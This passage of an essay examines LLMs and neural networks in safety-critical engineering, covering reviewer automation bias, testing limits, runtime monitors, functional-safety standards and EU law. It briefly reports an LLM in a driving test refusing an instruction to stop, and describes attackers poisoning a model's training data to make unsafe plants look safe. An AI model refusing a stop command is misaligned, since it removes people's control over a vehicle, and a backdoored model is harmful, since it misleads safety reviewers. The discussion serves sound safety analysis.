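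The evidence on experts doing their own work is more favourable than Green's summary, by a count of nine studies to four. Engineers can also often test an output directly, for example by running all eight combinations of the reactor's vote, whereas a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Green argues that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one. He may well be right about hazard lists, but code with a precise requirement is often easier to check than to write.

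He also argues that an algorithm that needs frequent correction should be improved or dropped. But engineering firms have always reviewed and corrected drafts written by competent people, so the need for correction does not by itself show that a source is unfit. Its fitness depends on how many errors remain after correction.

These replies do not address the point about blame. A licensed engineer who seals a drawing is accountable for its errors, but a manager may decide how many AI drafts that engineer has to review in a week. Under the rule, the engineer is then held responsible for a failure that the manager made likely.

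Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the use in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval. He would not ban algorithms in general or remove the human check. Getting public approval for every engineering tool would be impractical, but an independent assessor could ask for the same evidence. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, similarly wants qualification in safety engineering to cover the whole workflow, including how people use the tool, because qualifying the tool alone ignores its effect on their thinking.

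### What could improve the review

In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025), Zafar, Carella and Mata, researchers at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, analysed the hazards of using LLMs in safety work. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe actions and interactions as well as broken parts. They identified risks in the tool's behaviour and in how people work with it. They recommended validation practices and training for engineers, but said both still need testing in practice.

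Green reports from older research that training reduces some aspects of automation bias but does not remove it. Warnings seem even less effective. *Helpful or Harmful?* describes an experiment in which 76 participants used a version of ChatGPT designed to recommend MD5, an insecure algorithm, and warnings did not overcome their reliance on it.

Showing people their own mistakes looks more promising. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how well their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects that participants corrected rose from 28 to 51 percent. Every participant got the feedback, so practice may account for some of the rise. Their average confidence hardly changed.

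There is better evidence for having reviewers work out their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* and Green both cite experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice after first committing to an answer. Siddique explains why this should matter for hazard analysis. Engineers who see an AI's list first let it shape which kinds of hazard they consider relevant, put effort into checking its entries, and doubt hazards that it lacks. Managers may also shorten the schedule because the list took only minutes to produce.

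A hypothetical example shows how much these effects could reduce the share of hazards found. Suppose an engineer alone would find 80 percent of the reactor's hazards and the LLM 70 percent. If they work separately and their misses are independent, together they find 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 94 percent. Now suppose the engineer reads the LLM's list first, and each of the four effects cuts the chance of finding a missing hazard by a fifth. The engineer then finds only 0.8 × 0.8⁴, or about 33 percent, of the hazards the LLM missed. The total is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.33, or about 80 percent, the same as the engineer would have found without the LLM.

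Siddique's model multiplies the effects in this way, but nobody has measured them in safety engineering, and his figures are estimates. The direction of the effects is plausible, and as a simple precaution the engineer can list hazards before asking the LLM what is missing. This loses most of the time saved, which is probably why firms will be reluctant to do it.

The evidence on workload supports **limits on review volume**, though He and colleagues did not test one. They recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how closely, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. Experiments on time pressure are less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists who receive AI advice, notes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task. Teams that limit review volume should therefore also measure what reviewers catch.

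Medical researchers have also tested AI that stays silent on some cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found less harm overall from over-reliance, but clinicians missed more conditions that were present. Clinical cases differ from code, but engineers could also miss faults if they take an AI reviewer's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

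**Seeded errors**, which a team plants to see whether reviewers find them, would provide the missing measurement. They might also keep reviewers alert, though the drop from 12 in 24 to 1 in 11 suggests that this effect could fade quickly. To show with 95 percent confidence that review catches more than 93.3 percent of such errors, reviewers would have to find 44 in a row. The planted errors must resemble the tool's real ones, and the team must record them and remove them all afterwards. For a hazard list, the team could delete an entry it knows is correct, such as the failed cooling pump, and see whether the reviewer notices that it is missing.

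## What if the AI runs inside the safety-critical system?

A team can test its reviewers by planting errors in an LLM's draft, because someone reads the draft before anyone depends on it. There is no time to review the outputs of an AI component that runs inside the system. Suppose the reactor's operator installs a neural network that adjusts the feed and cooling valves ten times a second to get more product from each batch. Each adjustment takes effect immediately, so the engineers have to show in advance that the network will behave safely, including in conditions that were not in its training data.

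### Why a component is harder to justify

Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that aviation developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. A neural network consists of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match a large set of examples, so it has no lines of logic to connect to requirements. Engineers can write a requirement for the whole network, such as keeping the reactor's pressure below 15 bar, but they cannot divide it into smaller requirements and identify the weights that meet each one.

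For some components, even the overall requirement has no formal definition, so engineers cannot prove that the component meets it. A car's pedestrian detector should report a pedestrian whenever there is one, but nobody has defined "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Engineers can prove some properties of small networks with a few numerical inputs, which might help with the reactor's controller but not with a detector that uses camera images.

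Assurance therefore depends much more on testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, which makes evidence from operation more important. But the amount of operation needed can be enormous.

### How many hours of testing are enough?

Suppose a component fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If a test of T hours produces no failures, engineers can reject any rate that would have made such a clean run unlikely. At confidence C, "unlikely" means a probability below 1 − C, so the highest rate they cannot reject satisfies:

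e^(−λT) = 1 − C, which gives λ = −ln(1 − C) / T

If a system runs for T hours without failing, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/T per hour, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. For the same reason, 1,000 correct answers from an LLM rule out only error rates above roughly 3 in 1,000.

| Failure rate to show | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit running non-stop |
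|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| Below 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Below 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The last row shows the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners. If the component fails once during the test, the required test time rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

Two papers made this limit well known. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it first failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take 114 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) similarly concluded that nobody had a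 way to validate such levels of dependability in systems that rely on complex software.

The target of one failure in a billion hours is strict but seems reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Both papers are about conventional software, which faces the same limit but can be supported by other evidence. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2025) accepts in a draft of the new IEC 61508 that engineers cannot in general quantify failures caused by design faults. It still lets them claim the target failure rate if they have met all of the standard's requirements. Many of those requirements assume that engineers can specify, design and review the software piece by piece, which they cannot do with a neural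 network.

Finding and repairing faults during the test does not get around the limit. Butler and Finelli took data from six experimental programs and assumed that each would keep improving at the rate seen so far. On that assumption, finding just the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the aviation target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Repairing a neural network by retraining it is particularly risky because it can change every weight, so the hours of testing on the old version may provide little evidence about the new one.

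The limit is less severe for systems that act only occasionally. The reactor's shutdown system only has to work when the pressure gets too high, so engineers can count failures per demand instead of per hour. The strictest claim the draft standard allows for a single system of this kind is one failure in 100,000 demands. Showing that with 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about seven months at one a minute. The trials must also resemble real emergencies, which makes them harder to arrange.

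Not every component needs a failure rate as low as one in a billion, either. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human work is prone to failure, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Cars are similar, if the comparison is with human drivers.

### What prior evidence, simulation and fleets can add

Engineers usually have some evidence before a test starts, such as an analysis of the design or years of running a similar product. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but an optimistic starting belief can produce an optimistic answer. Conservative Bayesian inference tries to prevent this. Engineers state only the part of their belief they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable version of the rest.

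For example, suppose earlier evidence makes engineers 90 percent sure that a component fails at most once in 10 billion hours, ten times better than the aviation target. The least favourable assumption is that, if they are wrong, the true rate is only just above the target, because this is the hardest case to detect. Their odds of meeting the target are 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. A clean run of T hours multiplies the odds by e^((10⁻⁹ − 10⁻¹⁰)T), so they need:

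T = ln(19/9) / (0.9 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 830 million hours

This is less than a third of 3 billion hours, but still about 95,000 years. With a target of one failure in 10,000 hours and a prior belief of the same strength, the test shrinks from 30,000 hours to 8,300, which one unit can complete in under a year.

Published work on self-driving cars supports both halves of this result. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), relatively high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that for the most extreme targets, other evidence would have to justify very strong beliefs before the test began. It is unclear what evidence could justify such beliefs about a new neural network. Extrapolating from past improvement is also risky. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation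 in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) cautions that engineers cannot trust models of reliability growth in advance.

Simulation is better at finding failures than at showing that they are rare. It can supply billions of hours of testing, but only in situations that someone has put into the simulator. Suppose that one real hour in 10 million contains a combination of events the simulator lacks, and that the component fails in a tenth of those cases. Its real failure rate is then at least one in 100 million hours, ten times the target, and running the simulator longer will not reveal this.

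A fleet collects real hours much faster than a single test vehicle. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles. By the formula above, a self-driving system would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that it does better, the same figure a 2016 RAND study reached. A fleet of 2,500 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need about two years. That is feasible, but the company would get the evidence after putting the cars on public roads, and it would probably update the software several times in those two years. Strictly, the count starts again with each update unless the company can show that the old results still apply.

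### Enclosing the AI component

The main engineering answer is to avoid depending on the AI component for safety at all. A simple monitor watches the system and hands control to a simple fallback before anything dangerous happens. Engineers often call this runtime assurance. For the reactor, they could proceed as follows:

1. **Define the danger in terms of something measurable.** The vessel may burst at 20 bar.
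2. **Work out the worst the network could do.** With the feed valve fully open and the cooling off, the engineers calculate that the pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar a second.
3. **Choose a fallback that always reaches a safe state.** Closing the feed and flooding the vessel with coolant stops the rise within six seconds, so the pressure increases by at most 3 bar after the fallback starts.
4. **Set the limit.** Subtracting 3 bar for the delay and 0.5 bar for sensor error from 20 leaves 16.5 bar. The engineers choose 15 to leave a margin.
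5. **Keep the monitor separate.** It has its own sensors, power supply and valves, and the network can neither change its settings nor override it.

The monitor is the two-out-of-three shutdown controller from the earlier sections, and its voting logic is simple enough to verify fully. The argument for safety doesn't depend on the network's training, accuracy or reasoning. Even if the network sent random valve settings, the vessel would not burst, provided the calculations are right and the shutdown equipment works.

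However, the network affects how often the equipment has to act. Suppose the complete shutdown system, including the valves, fails once in 10,000 demands. If the pressure reaches the limit once a year, the vessel bursts about once in 10,000 years. A network that gets more product by running close to 15 bar might trigger the shutdown every week, and the vessel would then burst about once in 190 years. Engineers therefore need to limit the number of shutdowns too, for instance by disconnecting the network after the second one in a year. They can count shutdowns during normal operation, without waiting for an accident.

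*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. An AI system predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows operators the result, while an independent emergency shutdown system runs on conventional safety logic. The paper puts the AI in the category for systems with no effect on the safety function. That is fair for the automatic shutdown, but automation bias could still give the AI some influence on safety, because operators who trust a reassuring prediction might delay evacuating a room.

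### When no simple monitor can judge the output

The reactor is easier to monitor because a pressure sensor measures the danger directly. A pedestrian detector has no such sensor, and its output is the same whether the road is empty or it has missed a pedestrian. To tell the two apart, the monitor has to detect pedestrians itself, which is the problem the neural network was there to solve.

This problem is avoidable at low speed. A vehicle on a factory floor can carry a laser scanner that stops it for any solid object in its path. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle stops in about 1.3 metres, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared. The scanner does not have to identify the object, and a needless stop causes only a short delay.

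The same car needs about 111 metres to stop from 130 kilometres an hour. The monitor would have to brake for anything it detected at that distance, including a drifting plastic bag or an overhead sign that appears to be in the way on a slope. Braking hard on a motorway can itself cause a crash, so there may be no fallback that is always safe. The monitor would need to recognise objects to tell a bag from a child, and engineers would then have to justify it in the same way as the detector.

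A second detector, like a second reviewer, may miss the same things as the first. If each detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and the correlation between their misses is just 0.1, both will miss about one in 100,000, a thousand times more than if their misses were independent. Darkness or heavy rain could easily cause that much correlation. Butler and Finelli argue that engineers cannot assume separately written programs fail independently, and that experiments cannot establish that they do at such low failure rates.

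An LLM that controls a vehicle has some of the same problems and a few others. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 30 commands in a sandboxed set-up of Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which an LLM turns a driver's spoken request into a command for the car. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some models answered in under 0.1 seconds, but others took many seconds, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 42 metres in three seconds.

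The test shows that such failures occur but doesn't measure how often. Feakins and colleagues point out that a car maker who buys a general-purpose model has no control over its training data or design, although safety engineers normally want evidence about both. They also find it unclear how a safety monitor for such a system would work. Some of the monitoring seems manageable, since a stop button can bypass the LLM and a timer can reject late commands. But a monitor that judges whether a right turn is safe at a given moment has to understand the traffic, so it faces the perception problem again.

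If no simple monitor exists, engineers can restrict the conditions of use until a simple monitor is possible, as on the factory floor. Otherwise they have to rely on testing, fleet data and partial checks, such as detecting when a pedestrian disappears between two camera frames. This evidence may be enough to show that a system is safer than human drivers, but probably not to show a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

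### Technology classes and the new standards

The current edition of IEC 61508, Edition 2 from 2010, barely covers AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) cites an entry in the standard that does not recommend AI at safety integrity level 2 or above, on a scale from 1 to 4, and interprets DO-178C as a ban on AI in the most critical aircraft software. The paper probably reads too much into both texts. The IEC entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a running program, and DO-178C is an obstacle because it demands traceable requirements. In practice, the result is much the same, because an assessor has little basis for accepting a neural network at the higher levels.

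ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also called TR 5469, was the first detailed document on the subject. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. As a technical report, it offers guidance rather than binding requirements.

TR 5469 classifies an AI system in two ways. The usage level describes what the AI does, from A1, where it makes automatic decisions inside a safety system, to D, where separation prevents it from affecting the safety function. Levels B1 and B2 are for AI that engineers use only during development. The technology class describes how well existing methods work on the AI:

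- Class I: engineers can develop and review it with existing safety methods.
- Class II: existing methods are not enough on their own, so engineers need additional ones.
- Class III: existing methods do not work, and no adequate substitute is available.

The network that adjusts the reactor's valves could be at level D if the shutdown system is truly separate, and its class would then hardly matter. A pedestrian detector that triggers the emergency brake is at A1, so its class matters a great deal. The detector might count as class II if engineers can find enough additional evidence. An LLM that steers a car currently looks much closer to class III.

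The follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. DIN, the German standards institute, says Part 1 gives requirements for the same three uses of AI. Part 2 contains guidance and Part 3 contains examples. ISO/IEC closed voting on a committee draft of Part 3 on 10 April 2026, so at least that part was not yet final at that date.

IEC 61508 Edition 3 adopts the three technology classes but leaves most of the detail to the other documents. IEC (2026) lists the changes, which include definitions of the classes in Part 4 and a clarification of scope for AI in Part 1, with references to outside guidance. The 2025 draft of Part 1, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, applies to class I, and to class II only together with TS 22440. It does not apply to class III, although the hardware that runs a class III algorithm can still have a safety integrity level. The matching draft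 of Part 3, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, mentions all three classes, but the sentence is too garbled to tell which ones the draft includes.

If the final text keeps the wording of Part 1, a developer with a class II component will need TS 22440 to make much use of the standard. Edition 3 also changes the rules for AI tools by adding ratings for a tool's impact and for the detection of its errors, much like those in ISO 26262.

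The exact status of these documents matters, because a draft can influence an assessor but does not bind one.

| Document | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance on AI and functional safety | Published January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements, guidance and examples | In development; committee-draft vote on Part 3 closed 10 April 2026 |
| IEC 61508 Edition 3 | General safety standard with technology classes | Vote on Parts 1 to 4 closed 13 November 2026; no result listed two days later |
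| ISO/PAS 8800 | Guidance and requirements for AI in road vehicles | Published December 2024 |

After the vote closed, IEC's entries for Parts 2 and 3 of IEC 61508 still showed the documents as in development, so Edition 2 remained the published standard. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for Edition 3, though some other dates on the page are outdated.

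ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that are dangerous even when nothing has broken, such as a detector that works poorly in fog. Feakins and colleagues think the existing solutions are incomplete for LLMs. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether an AI system behaves as people intend. One of its suggestions is to specify values for the model, which for an LLM usually means giving it plain-text instructions. These instructions are hard to accept as a safety measure because the engineers still have to show that the model follows them.

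Aviation authorities are also still working on guidance for AI. EASA's 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, but not AI that acts without human supervision. In July 2026, Military Aerospace reported that EASA and the FAA were developing guidance that would adapt existing certification principles to AI. The magazine expects manufacturers to begin with narrow uses that engineers can verify thoroughly.

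### What EU law requires

Standards are mostly voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but the EU's AI Act is binding. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU product laws and needs an independent conformity assessment. It does the same for AI safety components used in operating critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

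An AI system that decided when to shut down the reactor would probably be high-risk, because the EU's pressure equipment law covers safety devices of this kind. It is less clear whether the network that adjusts the valves would be high-risk. If an independent monitor prevents the network's failures from endangering anyone, the operator could argue that the network is not a safety component.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, which fits the monitor-and-fallback design.

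Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output, and stop the system in a safe state. These measures should suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. Nobody can approve 36,000 pairs of valve settings an hour, so people overseeing a fast component have to watch for trouble and stop the system if it occurs. Even that is unrealistic in an emergency that lasts half a second, so an automatic fallback has to protect people.

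These duties were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products.

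Cars, aircraft and trains are largely outside these duties because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules under those laws. The best-known examples of safety-critical AI, such as a car's pedestrian detector, therefore do not have to comply with Article 14 directly.

The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027, before the postponed duties do. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Autonomous machines with such behaviour must stay within their defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct them at any time. It is debatable whether a network that no longer changes after training counts as self-evolving. A manufacturer would be wise to settle this with the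 assessment body early and to check the amended AI Act, since the Omnibus changed more than its dates.

Neither law seems to make an AI tool high-risk merely because engineers use it to design something dangerous. An LLM that writes a reactor's shutdown code or hazard list is not a component of the reactor. The AI Act places some duties on the developers of general-purpose models, but it does not require them to show that a model is fit for safety engineering. The manufacturer remains responsible for the finished product under the product laws, whether a person or an AI drafted the design.

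Some uses fall between tool and component. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) examines deep-learning systems that inspect class III medical devices, the EU's highest-risk class, during manufacture. Such a system resembles a tool because it never enters a patient's body, but if it passes a cracked heart valve and nobody inspects the valve again, its error reaches the patient as directly as a component's fault would.

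## Is it wrong to rely on what cannot be fully verified?

An engineer can apparently have an LLM draft a reactor's hazard list without breaking EU law, and the main safety standards allow this if the prescribed checks follow. People near the reactor could still have a fair complaint, because they never agreed to the risk, the engineer can't say how large it is, and nobody can inspect the reasoning behind the draft. But engineers have long relied on tools whose inner workings they can't inspect, and refusing a useful tool may also lead to deaths.

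### What the critics want to ban

Mary (Missy) Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former Navy pilot, argues in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) that generative AI should have no influence over the control of a weapon or any other system that can directly or indirectly injure or kill someone. The ban would last until developers can reliably predict hallucinations (made-up outputs) and have access to real-world test facilities.

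She mainly criticises AI that is a component of the system itself. She does not discuss an LLM that drafts ordinary code for engineers to check, though "indirectly" could be read broadly enough to include this. The trade association AFCEA reported that she objected at a conference to companies putting generative AI "inside of any safety-critical system", especially if no government body can evaluate it. A later paper, *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems* (2026), favours strict governance and testing over outright bans for AI weapons in general, but still calls generative AI highly unsuitable for them.

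Heidy Khlaaf's criticism also applies to AI tools. She and Sofia Guerra call generative AI unfit for writing nuclear licensing documents in a report that the AI Now Institute cites in demanding a ban. In a piece for the institute on military AI, Khlaaf argues that LLMs fall far short of the reliability that safety-critical systems need, however much oversight they have. She sees little practical difference between a model that advises a person and one that acts alone, because the person is prone to automation bias.

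In *The AI Danger In the Making*, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), whose members study how people work with machines, urges the US Congress to prohibit AI in critical applications unless the AI meets certain conditions.

| Who | What they would prohibit | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings | Generative AI that influences the control of weapons or other safety-critical systems | Once hallucinations are predictable and test facilities exist |
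| AI Now Institute | Generative AI in US nuclear permitting | No condition stated |
| HFES | AI in critical applications such as aviation, healthcare and power systems | Once it has safeguards, including support for human oversight, and careful testing |

None of these proposals clearly covers an LLM that drafts shutdown code for a chemical reactor, but the arguments behind them might. Those arguments differ from Ladkin's objection, which was about whether such code can satisfy the standards.

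### Consent

The first argument for prohibition runs as follows:

1. The people near the reactor have not agreed to any risk that the LLM adds.
2. It is wrong to expose people to a risk they have not agreed to.
3. Therefore, it is wrong to use the LLM.

Cummings makes a similar complaint about self-driving cars. State agencies decided the risk of injury or death was worth accepting, which in her view leaves the public to bear "the brunt of testing".

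As it stands, the argument from consent would also rule out the compiler, the steel supplier and the newly qualified analyst, because nobody asked the neighbours about them either. If each neighbour had a veto over each of these, nobody could build anything. Societies usually replace individual consent with a public decision about how much risk is tolerable and for what purpose.

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that American safety limits came largely from deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts, and that nuclear risks were justified because the public got low-carbon electricity in return. They object that the US government is now loosening those limits by executive order to supply AI data centres, which leaves the public with the risk but not the benefit. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West reject the claim that an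 AI race with China justifies exposing the public to such risks.

The consent argument is a good one against changing the limit without asking the public, but it is weaker against using a drafting tool, which doesn't change the limit. If the reactor still meets the limit, the neighbours get what they were promised in the public decision, but if nobody can show that it does, the engineer has changed the terms without asking them. The argument therefore depends on whether the engineer can bound the risk.

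### A risk that nobody can bound

The argument about unknown risk does not depend on consent:

1. An engineer may impose a risk on others only with good evidence that it is tolerably small.
2. Nobody can say how often an LLM will make a dangerous mistake.
3. Therefore, an engineer may not rely on an LLM.

Cummings supports the claim about LLMs mainly with results from GPT-4, which made successful plans in roughly 12 percent of attempts in one study and hallucinated at an estimated rate of 28.6 percent in scientific writing. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current models. Her condition for lifting the ban will stay relevant longer, because she asks developers to predict when errors will happen as well as make them rarer. For instance, if shadows in tunnels cause a car to detect objects that are not there, brighter headlights might solve the problem, but someone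 would first have to know that shadows are the cause.

However, an LLM's mistake harms people only if the checks miss it. Testing all eight combinations of the reactor's voting logic shows that it contains no errors, no matter how unreliable the LLM is. The argument therefore holds only if the checks cannot bound the risk either, which is true of only some outputs.

Nobody can prove that a hazard list is complete, whether an LLM or a person wrote it, but human practice has a record. Suppose that a country's chemical plants have run for a total of 20,000 years on hazard lists written by people, and that missing hazards caused four bursts, or one in 5,000 years. That record shows roughly how dangerous the practice is, even though nobody fully verified any of the lists. To show with 95 percent confidence that LLM-written lists are no worse, plants would have to run on them for a total of about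 15,000 years without such a burst. With 300 plants, that would take 50 years, and the model would be obsolete long before then.

This is a strong reason not to replace the engineers' analysis with an LLM's, but a much weaker reason not to ask an LLM for additions to the engineers' finished list, because additions cannot remove a hazard already on it. The old record still applies as long as the engineers work as carefully as before.

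Guerra and Khlaaf also warn that someone might cause the errors deliberately. An attacker who tampered with a model or its training data could make the model produce licensing documents that seem to show an unsafe plant is safe. Error rates from ordinary testing would then be a poor guide, because the attacker would choose errors that reviewers tend to miss. A proof would still protect the voting code but not the hazard list.

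### Who can answer for the output?

The remaining argument for prohibition is about responsibility:

1. Somebody must be able to explain and defend every decision that affects safety.
2. Nobody can inspect the reasoning behind an LLM's output.
3. Therefore, no decision that affects safety may rest on an LLM's output.

Guerra and Khlaaf base their case on a similar principle, that licensing documents exist to ensure that the people responsible for a risk understand and control it. British nuclear regulators require operators to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards" through a systematic safety assessment.

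The conclusion does not follow, because defending a decision is different from explaining how someone first thought of it. An engineer can defend the voting code by showing that it meets the requirement and explaining why the requirement is right. A colleague may suggest a good design without being able to say where the idea came from. Nobody can defend a decision that has no recorded reasons, and people make such decisions too.

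Ji (2026), in *AI as Consumer and Participant*, gives an example based on the specification of SysML, a language that engineers use to describe systems. A sample requirement says that a car must stop from 100 kilometres an hour within 10 metres on a poor road. At 27.8 metres per second, this takes a deceleration of:

27.8² / (2 × 10) ≈ 38.6 metres per second squared

That is about 3.9 times the acceleration of gravity, which is more than tyres can achieve on any road. The requirement gives no source or calculation for the 10 metres. The requirement only illustrates the language, and no real car depends on it, but Ji considers it representative of competent current practice. When Ji asked Claude about the number, Claude identified it as physically impossible.

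A more serious worry, also raised in the nuclear dispute, is that engineers who did not do the work themselves may not understand a decision well enough to defend it. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, distinguishes struggle that helps people write a good safety case, because it teaches them how the system works, from struggle they must overcome to write one, such as managing hundreds of cross-references. Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, similarly thinks that some safety analyses are valuable for the insight people gain by making them, which nobody can see by inspecting the result.

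The distinction suggests that engineers should automate the clerical work and do the thinking themselves. But Bloomfield notes that editorial problems can lead to "Eureka moments". A firm therefore cannot be sure in advance which tasks are merely clerical, so it would be wise to test what its engineers understand after they have used the tool.

### The comparison with compilers and simulators

Ji makes the case for conditional use. His subject is model-based systems engineering, in which engineers describe a whole system in one shared digital model instead of separate documents. He thinks that the worry about LLMs in regulated industries rests on a "category confusion", because the LLM only helps people write and query the model. It is not part of the certified product or the certification process. His argument has this structure:

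1. Engineers may use tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, if qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process.
2. An LLM that drafts material and answers questions is a tool of this kind.
3. Therefore, engineers may use it on the same terms.

Ji is right that an argument against AI components does not automatically apply to tools. Most of Cummings's evidence is about systems that act before anyone can check them. But Guerra and Khlaaf do not confuse the two. They know that the LLM is only a drafting tool, and they doubt that people can verify its drafts well enough.

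It also matters which older tool an LLM is supposed to resemble:

| Tool | What engineers can compare its output with | Usual effect of a small change in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The definition of the programming language | A change that follows the language's rules |
| Reactor simulator | Measurements from real equipment | A small change in the result |
| LLM that drafts the vote | The written requirement | Possibly a quite different draft |
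| LLM that drafts the hazard list | No complete list exists | Possibly the loss of a hazard |

The compiler is a poor precedent for Ji's argument because engineers mostly don't verify a compiler's output. They rely on evidence that the compiler is reliable, and a general-purpose LLM lacks such evidence. At most, the comparison would show that engineers may leave LLM output unchecked, which Ji does not claim.

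A simulator is a closer match, since engineers can't fully verify its predictions either. They might compare its predictions with measurements at 5, 10 and 15 bar, then trust it at 12 bar because the same physical equations apply. The predictions can be wrong near a sudden change, such as a runaway reaction, but engineers usually know roughly where to expect one. They have no similar reason to trust an LLM between the cases they tested. It may describe one cooling system correctly and invent a valve in another that looks almost the same.

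The comparison works best for an unqualified code generator whose output engineers check. The standards already allow that arrangement, and using an LLM to draft the voting code fits it well. The requirement that engineers check the output also rules out relying on an LLM for the complete hazard list.

Ji's own findings also limit the argument. He reports that different tools can give different answers about the same engineering model, and that the model contains nothing to show which answer is right. He wants engineers to record where each value came from and whether anyone has confirmed it, to label contributions from AI, and to have a named person approve them. He says this isn't current practice, so his argument justifies a way of working that most firms have yet to adopt.

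### What refusing the tools would cost

Critics of AI tools can underestimate the harm that current practice does. Supporters of earlier use can argue that:

1. People make mistakes in engineering, and existing hazards kill people while better systems are delayed.
2. Imperfect AI tools would reduce the mistakes or shorten the delay.
3. Therefore, refusing the tools until they are nearly perfect costs lives.

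The best-known argument of this kind is about automated cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, compared allowing such cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Waiting led to more deaths in almost all the futures they modelled, sometimes hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

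In a simplified calculation, if human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year and self-driving cars that are 10 percent safer do a quarter of the driving instead, about 1,000 fewer people die each year. Waiting ten years for better cars then means 10,000 more deaths, which the better cars have to offset later. Cars released early may also improve faster because their developers learn from experience on the road.

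The argument assumes that the cars are 10 percent safer. Developers can eventually test that by counting crashes, but no comparable measure exists yet for LLM-written hazard analyses. Mistakes in a plant's design also tend to last longer than mistakes in a car's software, which the maker can update.

Suppose that an old shutdown system allows one burst in 1,000 years and its replacement allows one in 10,000. An LLM lets the operator install the replacement a year sooner, but its undetected errors raise the risk for the 20 years that the new system runs. The extra risk cancels the benefit if it exceeds:

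(0.001 − 0.0001) × 1 / 20 = 0.000045 a year

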